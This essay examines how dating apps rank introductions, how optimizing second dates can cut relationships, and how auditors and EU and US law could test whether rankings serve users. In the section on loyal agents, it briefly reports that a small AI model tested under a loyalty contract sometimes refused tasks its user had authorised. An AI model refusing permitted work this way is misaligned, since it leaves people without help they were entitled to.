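Second dates are an appealing surrogate for relationships because they happen within weeks and take some commitment. They are also more informative than satisfaction with a first date. In Hinge's early tests, according to Engadget (2018), 72 percent of users wanted a second date, but 90 percent called their first dates great, so that rating hardly separated good introductions from bad ones.

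Suppose a service arranges 1,000 first dates, half of them between two people who both want a relationship. Of these serious pairs, 30 percent have a second date, and 40 percent of those are together a year later. The other pairs are dating for fun. Of these, 60 percent have a second date, but only 5 percent of those are together a year later. The company sees 450 second dates and 75 relationships, and concludes that every six second dates produce one relationship.

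It then trains its software to produce as many second dates as possible. The software learns that pairs looking for fun have more second dates, so it arranges 900 dates for them and only 100 for pairs looking for something serious.

| | Old ranking | Trained on second dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second dates | 450 | 570 |
| Relationships after a year, as predicted | 75 | 95 |
| Relationships after a year, in fact | 75 | 39 |

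The company would record a 27 percent improvement even though the number of relationships fell by almost half. Its formula was accurate for the old ranking but became wrong because the software changed which pairs had second dates.

The company could repair this formula by counting a serious pair's second date as 0.4 of a relationship and any other pair's as 0.05, which correctly predicts 39 relationships. But the software would still be optimizing the score, and could raise it in other ways. For example, if the company offered a free dinner to couples who met again, the score would rise because some people would go on second dates just for the meal.

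The lasting remedy is to keep checking the formula against the relationships users form. The service could leave the old ranking running in some regions for a year or more, compare relationships there with those elsewhere, and refit the formula. It doesn't need a long test of every change, which managers may object to because they will have changed the ranking a dozen times by the end and because users in regions with the worse ranking lose out. A few long tests can show whether the formula still works, and the service can then use it to judge the results of many short tests. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

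### Protecting the people it recommends

When the service shows Mei to Ken, she may get an approach she doesn't want. A ranking can take account of this by subtracting a cost:

score = chance of a match − *c* × chance that he likes her and she doesn't like him back

Here *c* is how bad an unwanted like is compared with how good a match is. The company could estimate *c* by asking the people who receive the likes. In the earlier example, Ken had a 12 percent chance of a match with Mei and a 28 percent chance of sending her an unwanted like. The chances were 10 and 10 percent for Yui, and 3 and 57 percent for Aya.

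| *c* | Mei | Yui | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.090 | −0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.080 | −0.084 |

Even a small penalty makes Aya's score negative, so the service shouldn't show her to Ken, although he would like her best. With a penalty of 0.2, Yui moves ahead of Mei.

Harassment shouldn't be part of this sum, because no amount of enjoyment for one user makes up for it. The service should remove the people responsible. Hinge's *What is We Met* tells users that they can report a disrespectful date and that the company will never share their feedback with matches. Match Group says that Tinder's facial verification has cut users' interactions with bad actors by more than half.

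Users who are searching might fear that protecting others from unwanted attention will leave them with fewer matches. *MODE* (2026) suggests that a ranking can suit both sides without reducing matches. In simulations using data from a large dating platform, with 1,000 people on each side, its method produced over 10 percent more expected matches than the other methods that give everyone a fixed list. The number of matches doesn't measure the burden of unwanted attention, though, and some people would accept more of it for a better chance of meeting someone. The service could let each user choose how many likes to receive in a week.

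### Being candid about what it can't predict

A service should show a compatibility score only if the score predicts how well two people get on when neither of them has seen it. Research on attraction suggests most scores would fail this test. The service could still tell a user what it does know, such as that he and a match both want children. If it can't tell which of three women he would like best, it should say so. It should also label profiles whose owners have paid to rank higher.

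The best argument for showing a score anyway comes from OkCupid's experiment, in which false high scores got more people talking. An honest service may therefore start fewer conversations. But Ken's evenings are limited, and seeing a woman because of an invented score leaves him less time to meet someone else. False scores also work only while people trust them.

A candid company may also lose customers to rivals that promise more. A rule that binds every service would remove this disadvantage, as the British ruling against eHarmony's "scientifically proven" advertisement did for one kind of claim.

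### What ranking experiments have found

No dating service has published an experiment that ranks people by later satisfaction, but video and social media companies have tested something similar using short surveys.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Only 48 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching a viewer's interests really did. A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63 percent, and Meta added the model's predictions to the ranking.

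The Chinese video company Kuaishou asked viewers whether they were satisfied with a video. According to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the survey appeared on about 0.5 percent of views and fewer than 2 percent of viewers who saw it responded, which is at most one answer per 10,000 views. The researchers gave these answers their own part of the model so that the far more plentiful clicks wouldn't outweigh them.

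Researchers outside the platforms have also changed people's feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder, add or replace posts for 9,386 people over six months. They tested five rankings that favoured constructive posts or reliable news. Taken together, the rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties.

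| Experiment | What users reported | How much they used the service |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Engagement +5.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 7 days | Satisfied +0.5 to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7 to −1.1% | Watch time about +0.5% |
| Stray and colleagues, 6 months | Slightly worse experiences, no change in well-being | Facebook −0.37 and Reddit −0.2 minutes a day, X +0.32 |

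In the companies' own tests, asking users what they thought did not reduce engagement. But companies are more likely to launch and describe changes that also help the business. Other changes have reduced engagement. *Bonsai* (2025) cites Meta's 2020 experiments, in which feeds closer to chronological order reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 6,488 people that based recommendations on either their actual preferences or the preferences they wished they had. People clicked somewhat less on the second kind, but felt better off and were willing to pay more for it. A company that charges users could therefore gain from offering such recommendations, even if a company that sells advertising would not.

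Following users' stated preferences can also cause social harm. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reordered tweets for 806 users according to whether they said they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The new ranking was less angry than Twitter's own, mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A dating service that followed stated wishes closely might likewise please people by showing them fewer people unlike themselves.

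The wording of the survey matters even more for dating. Bakhshi and colleagues, who work at Meta, compared three survey questions about videos. Viewers' answers to how likely they were to return for similar posts helped predict who would return the next day, raising accuracy from 78 to 83 percent, so the team based its ranking on that question. Their answers to whether a video was worth their time didn't help. If a dating service asked users how likely they were to return for similar introductions, Mei would answer "very unlikely" on the day she got engaged, and the software would learn to avoid introductions like hers.

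### A legal duty of loyalty

A company that gains from keeping people single may not make these changes voluntarily. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating large digital companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that build or deploy AI agents for consumers, which could cover an AI matchmaker such as Known.

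A duty of loyalty like a lawyer's would forbid a dating service from delaying a promising introduction to sell another month's subscription. It would also restrict what the company could do with users' answers about sex, health or past relationships. But a lawyer normally can't act for both sides of a dispute, and a dating service owes loyalty to both Mei and Ken. A trustee with several beneficiaries is a better model, because the trustee must treat them all impartially. The service could then decline to show Mei to Ken for her sake, but it couldn't do so because another man pays more.

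In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen doubt that giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users would achieve much. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and they can't be loyal to both shareholders and users when users' interests conflict with profit. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would make people complacent about companies' market share and reliance on surveillance. A duty of loyalty for dating services would still leave Match Group in control of Tinder, Hinge and dozens of other apps.

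*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) answers this critique. The conflict with shareholders seems easier to resolve, because directors must already pursue profit within the law, and a statutory duty to users would limit them much as a minimum wage does. The objection about market power is stronger, but a government can both impose a duty of loyalty and block mergers.

The duty would be hardest to enforce when a company makes poor introductions. Ken can't prove that a better match was available, and the company can truthfully reply that nobody could have known. A court could more easily judge why the company chose a ranking if the company kept records of the alternatives it tested.

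### Software that works for the user

Ken could instead use his own software agent, which might search several apps, reorder their candidates by what he has said he wants, and silence notifications after eleven at night. Schleef (2026) found some demand for such help. In an experiment, people chose better options when an algorithm served only them than when it was biased, and on the whole they were willing to pay for better recommendations.

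The agent also has to be loyal to its user. The Loyal Agents project, run by Stanford researchers with Consumer Reports, is trying to ensure this by contract. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Greenwood then gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a written contract with such duties and tested it on 47 situations.

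In the April 2026 results, the model passed 33 of 40 consumer tests and all seven business tests. In a common type of failure, it was too cautious and refused a task the user had authorised. Only two of the consumer tests checked whether a conflict of interest, such as a seller's payment, would sway it. It passed both, but two tests are weak evidence of how it would behave under commercial pressure. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the companies that train, host and supply tools to an agent all shape what it does, so no single party can take responsibility for its loyalty.

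An agent would make less difference on a dating app than in a shop. It can reorder the women the service shows Ken, but it can't find the ones the service leaves out. The service may also block it. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds in a desktop browser but not in mobile apps, where most swiping happens. An agent loyal to Ken also has no duty to Mei. If every man's agent sent 100 charming messages a day, Mei would need her own agent to read them.

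A law could make such agents more useful by requiring large services to let them search every profile their user is eligible to see. Mei would have to agree before Ken's agent could read her profile, because software that can read it can also copy it.

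## How an outside auditor could test a service

A dating company could announce that it now ranks people by how past relationships turned out, and nobody outside would know whether that was true. Even if it was, the new ranking might work no better than the old one. An auditor would want to know whether the system does what the company says, what the company built it to increase, and whether it makes users better off.

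The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A company might truthfully say that subscribers get no advantage and build its ranking to increase retention, yet that ranking might still produce more relationships than any other. Another company might train its software on marriages without helping anyone, because marriages are hard to predict.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
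|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether the service treats users as the company says | Why it does so, or how users fare |
| Data donated by users | What real users saw and did | Whom the service left off their lists |
| Code and experiment records | What the company tries to increase | Whether users benefit |
| Randomised comparison | Whether one ranking leaves users better off than another | How either ranking works, or what the company intended |

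### Test accounts and donated data

An auditor can set up test accounts for invented people and record whom the service shows them. Suppose a company says that paying doesn't change whom a user sees. The auditor could create 50 pairs of accounts that are identical except that one in each pair subscribes, then compare the profiles shown to subscribers and non-subscribers. A clear difference would refute the company's statement.

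Researchers often audit social media this way because they can observe only how a platform responds to what an account does. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, makes this point about recommender systems in general. These audits need careful setup. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, researchers ran automated browsers on machines inside the country and used each test account only once, so that one run couldn't affect the next. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that consider each item before responding and can vary a user's characteristics separately from their behaviour. On a dating app, such agents could make the same choices from two accounts, one listing an age of 30 and the other 45.

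Audit results can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that TikTok's personalisation had changed significantly. The work took about nine person-months. The auditors also obtained the data TikTok held on their accounts, which suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. Without that data, they might have concluded that likes hardly affect anyone's feed.

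Test accounts on a dating service also affect real users, unlike test accounts on YouTube. An invented man appears on real women's lists, and some of them will hope to hear from him. Researchers may also face legal risks for using false identities, one of the research methods that *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) examines. Outside studies of dating recommendations are rare, although *Exploring Gender Disparities in Bumble's Match Recommendations* (2023) is one.

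An auditor can avoid inventing people by asking real users for their records. European data protection law lets Ken request a copy of the data a company holds about him, which he can give to the auditor. But volunteers may be unusually disappointed or unusually keen, and Ken's records won't list the women the service never showed him. The auditor could look for those women among other volunteers in the same city, but if one user in a hundred volunteers, only about one pair in 10,000 will consist of two volunteers.

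### What published code leaves out

An auditor can try to find out what a company wants its system to increase by reading whatever code the company has published. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender system, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how it builds a user's timeline. Working back from the finished timeline, they followed each step through about 615,000 lines of code until they reached either an explanation or something X hadn't released.

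They found 13 such dead ends, some of them at the most important points. X's system predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. The published code sets all 30 weights to zero, and X supplies the real ones when the system runs, so readers can see which kinds of engagement X predicts but not which ones raise a post's score.

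A dating service could publish equally uninformative code. Suppose its score for each woman on Ken's list is

*a* × chance of a match + *b* × chance that Ken renews his subscription

A service with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 optimizes only for matches, while one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 optimizes only for renewals. Both use the same formula, so the auditor needs the company's values for *a* and *b*.

Published code can also mislead because some of it may no longer run. In 2023, X's code boosted posts by anyone with a paid blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 when ranking them for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. By the 2025 release, X had removed these boosts or left them in unused code. The checkmark still goes into a ranking model that X hasn't published, so paying might raise an author's posts, lower them or make no difference. An auditor checking whether a dating service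 favours paying members could run into the same problem.

Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one of the audits inspected source code directly, and it didn't concern a recommender system.

### The decisive experiment

Showing whether a ranking leaves users better off requires a randomised comparison, and some platforms have run their own. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* mentions X's test comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds, and several tests by Meta. The paper describes these experiments as the best way to identify effects, but they are rare, and platforms decide whether to run them.

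For a dating service, the auditor would assign users at random to one of three rankings:

1. the company's current ranking;
2. a ranking trained on which introductions led to lasting relationships;
3. a simple published rule, such as CoupLink's chance of a match with a limit on how often each person appears.

All three rankings would draw on the same members, so a large pool couldn't make a poor ranking look good. After a year, an independent organisation would ask everyone, including people who had deleted the app, whether they were in a relationship of at least six months that they were glad to be in. Users shouldn't know which ranking they have, since OkCupid's false match scores showed that expectations alone can change how people behave.

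The auditor would draw a different conclusion from each pattern of results. The percentages here are invented examples of the share of users in a lasting relationship after a year.

| Current ranking | Trained on relationships | Simple rule | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 10% | The company could serve its users better |
| 12% | 12% | 10% | Its objective does no visible harm |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The choice among these rankings hardly matters |
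| 8% | 10% | 10% | Users would do better with a published formula |

The last row would be the most damaging for the company, because it couldn't blame the result on compatibility being hard to predict. The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because the ranking trained on relationships may have had too little data, and a better one might still help.

The experiment would also measure the company's conflict of interest. If the second ranking produced more relationships but less income, we would know roughly how much the company would lose by adopting it. If it raised both, the company would have no commercial reason to keep the old one. The auditor should count unwanted messages to women like Mei, too.

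### How many people it would take

Suppose the true rates are 10 percent with one ranking and 12 percent with another. The usual standard allows a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5 percent significance) and requires an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). These correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

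*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.12, this is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group. Three groups would need about 11,500 people. Comparing every pair of rankings takes three tests, which makes a false alarm more likely, and a common correction for this raises the number to about 5,100 per group.

These are people who answer the survey, so if only half do, the auditor must enrol twice as many.

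If the survey counts partners met anywhere, the auditor doesn't have to decide which app to credit, but more users will have a partner for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Distinguishing a group where 30 percent have a partner from one where 32 percent do takes about 8,400 people per group. A large service could still find that many within a few days of sign-ups.

### Why whole cities may have to change together

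The calculation assumes that one user's ranking doesn't affect another user's result, but on a dating service it does, because users compete for the same partners. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's response depends on which version other people received as well as on their own (Karrer, Shi and Bhole, 2021).

Suppose 200 men in a city use a dating service, and 20 women there are ready to start a relationship with one of them. The auditor gives half the men a new ranking that shows them to these women sooner. Twelve men with the new ranking find a partner, compared with eight with the old one. The new ranking looks 50 percent better, but if every man had it, there would still be only 20 couples.

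Interference can also hide an improvement. In *The pitfalls of A/B testing in social networks*, Brenton McMenamin, who ran experiments at OkCupid, imagines a rule that makes some users write at least 500 characters in their profiles. Those users would get better messages, but everyone else would also benefit from reading better profiles. Comparing the two groups could show little difference even though the rule had helped both.

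The usual remedy is to give everyone in an area the same ranking and compare areas. City limits make poor boundaries, because people downtown date people in the suburbs, who date people further out. McMenamin counted the messages between each pair of places in the United States and Canada and used an algorithm to draw boundaries that few messages crossed. The best map had 36 regions, and about 95 percent of messages, likes and profile views were between people in the same region.

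This has a price, which McMenamin describes as considerably less statistical power. People in one city share a job market, a ratio of men to women and a culture of dating, so a city may have more relationships than another whatever the ranking. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the true rate between cities with the same ranking, and *m* the number of people surveyed in each. The number of cities needed per group is then

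*k* = 7.84 × ([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*m* + 2*σ*²) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For the same comparison of 10 and 12 percent, with 500 people surveyed in each city, this gives:

| Variation between cities (*σ*) | Cities per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 12 | 6,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 24 | 12,000 |
| 3 percentage points | 43 | 21,500 |

Surveying more people in the same cities soon stops helping. With a variation of 2 points, the auditor needs at least 16 cities per group even if everyone in them answers. OkCupid's 36 regions would give each of the three rankings only 12, enough to detect a difference of about 2.8 points but not 2. The tests in Houston and Kanto each changed one region at a time, so they were even less able to detect small effects.

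The auditor can recover some of this power by adjusting for each city's results from the year before. If these accounted for three-quarters of the variance between cities, a standard deviation of 2 points would shrink to 1, and about 12 cities per group would be enough. A national experiment at OkCupid's scale would then be barely feasible, though with so few cities it would be safer to add one or two more to each group.

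### Looking through old experiments

A year-long national trial is expensive, and the company may already have much of the evidence an auditor needs. Dating companies test many changes on some of their users before deciding whether to launch them. An auditor could collect the records of these tests, look for changes that raised retention but lowered reported relationships, and check which of those changes the company launched.

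Suppose a company has run 200 tests that measured both results. The numbers are invented.

| Effect of the change | Tests | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| More retention, more relationships | 60 | 54 |
| More retention, fewer relationships | 40 | 30 |
| Less retention, more relationships | 40 | 6 |
| Less retention, fewer relationships | 60 | 3 |

The first and last rows reveal little, because any company would make much the same decisions. In the middle rows, where managers had to choose between retention and relationships, they launched 75 percent of the changes that kept people on the service at the expense of relationships, and 15 percent of those that did the reverse. This would be strong evidence of the company's objective, regardless of its mission statement.

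The auditor should look at the pattern across all the rows in the company's files, because a single row would prove much less. Most tests are too small to measure effects on relationships well. If 400 changes had no effect on relationships, about ten would still appear to reduce them significantly. Managers may also have rejected a change because it was slow or expensive to run. From the whole pattern, the auditor could estimate how many relationships managers were willing to give up for each additional point of retention.

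The records can't show ideas that nobody tested. Many companies may also never have measured relationships, in which case the auditor would learn only that managers didn't know how their decisions affected what most users came for. Hinge's questions about first dates would allow at least a partial check.

### What European law allows

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of the access they would need, but its strongest rules apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to minors or public health, and undergo an independent audit every year. They publish the results. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found the reports long and hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir built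 a public library where people can search the reports with an AI assistant. Vetted researchers can also request unpublished data to study systemic risks.

The two best-known dating apps are well below the threshold. Tinder's *Regulatory disclosures* reports fewer than 15 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2024, and Bumble's *Digital Services Act Monthly active recipients* reports "well below 45 million" a year later. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the EU had designated some 25 platforms by September 2026, and its notes mention social media, shopping and pornography but not dating. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the August additions as ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit. Facebook Dating might be an exception because it runs inside a designated platform, but that depends on whether regulators treat it as part of Facebook.

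Tinder and Bumble must disclose, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems. An auditor can use test accounts to check these disclosures, but the requirement doesn't give the auditor a right to see experiment records.

Even above the threshold, those records might be hard to get. The Act never defines "data", and platforms tend to read it as ready-made sets of anonymous totals, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). A researcher would also have to show that the request concerned a systemic risk. Compulsive use might qualify, but a slightly lower chance of finding a partner isn't an obvious example. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act, a finding TikTok calls "entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).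 It reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook in July (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

The Commission enforces researchers' right to data. Bekavac and Mayer recount that in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one concerning data access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

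A second law could cover dating services of any size. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. It would ban all companies that sell to consumers online from using interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate them. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position by mid-November, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

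Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company that misled Ken into staying for another month might therefore break the law even if he bought nothing new. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

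Its requirements are fairly modest. For features such as uninterrupted scrolling, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). An off switch might help Ken get to bed earlier, but it wouldn't change which women the service showed him.

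### What American law allows

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by companies of any size. Deception is the easier charge when a company has made a specific promise. If a company advertised that it always showed users their most compatible matches first, the commission could compare that claim with records showing that the company put renewals ahead of likely subscribers' interests.

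A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Users can hardly avoid a bias they can't see, but the commission would still have to prove the injury. A randomised comparison could prove it by showing how many relationships users had lost.

The commission can also investigate before it accuses anyone. Section 6(b) of the same act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions about how they do business. It could use this power to request records of past experiments from several dating companies at once and publish a summary without revealing their trade secrets.

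### Privacy, secrets and gaming the audit

A dating service has records of its users' sexual orientation, whom they find attractive and what they write to each other. A leak could break up a marriage or get someone fired, and in some countries it could endanger their life. This is a good reason not to hand over whole databases, but for the main experiment the auditor needs to know only which ranking each person got and how they answered the survey.

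For anything more, the auditor could send the company a program to run on its own computers and get back only totals. Totals can still identify people in small groups. If a report listed one gay man over 60 in a small town who had found a partner, his neighbours might know who he was, so the auditor should combine such groups with others or leave them out. Users should be able to refuse the survey, and the company should tell them that a trial is under way.

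Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors. Bekavac and Mayer add that publishing all of a platform's moderation rules would help people evade them, and scammers on dating apps would surely try. But a randomised comparison measures only the ranking's results, so the auditor doesn't need to see how the ranking works. Where the auditor does need code or weights, a confidentiality agreement can protect them. A company that objects even to publishing the share of users who found a partner is protecting its reputation more than its methods.

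It is harder to stop a company from gaming the audit. The company could recognise test accounts and show them better lists, improve its ranking only for the year of the audit, or quietly encourage couples in one group to answer the survey. Outsiders who receive a copy of its code can't confirm that the same code runs on its servers.

The auditor can make each of these tricks harder. The auditor, not the company, should choose the cities and assign the rankings, and an independent survey team should contact users without knowing which ranking they had. To detect a ranking improved only for the audit, the auditor could compare the lists in the company's logs from before and after the company learned of the trial. The auditor could also use volunteers' own accounts, which are harder for the company to single out than invented ones. A few regions could stay on the simple rule permanently, so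 the company could never be sure when the comparison was over.

A company can still avoid creating the evidence an auditor would need. Managers who expect an auditor to read their old experiments may stop asking users about relationships, so that no record can show a conflict between those relationships and retention. A rule that gave auditors access to existing records would therefore reward the companies that measured the least, unless it also required every large service to measure how its users fared.
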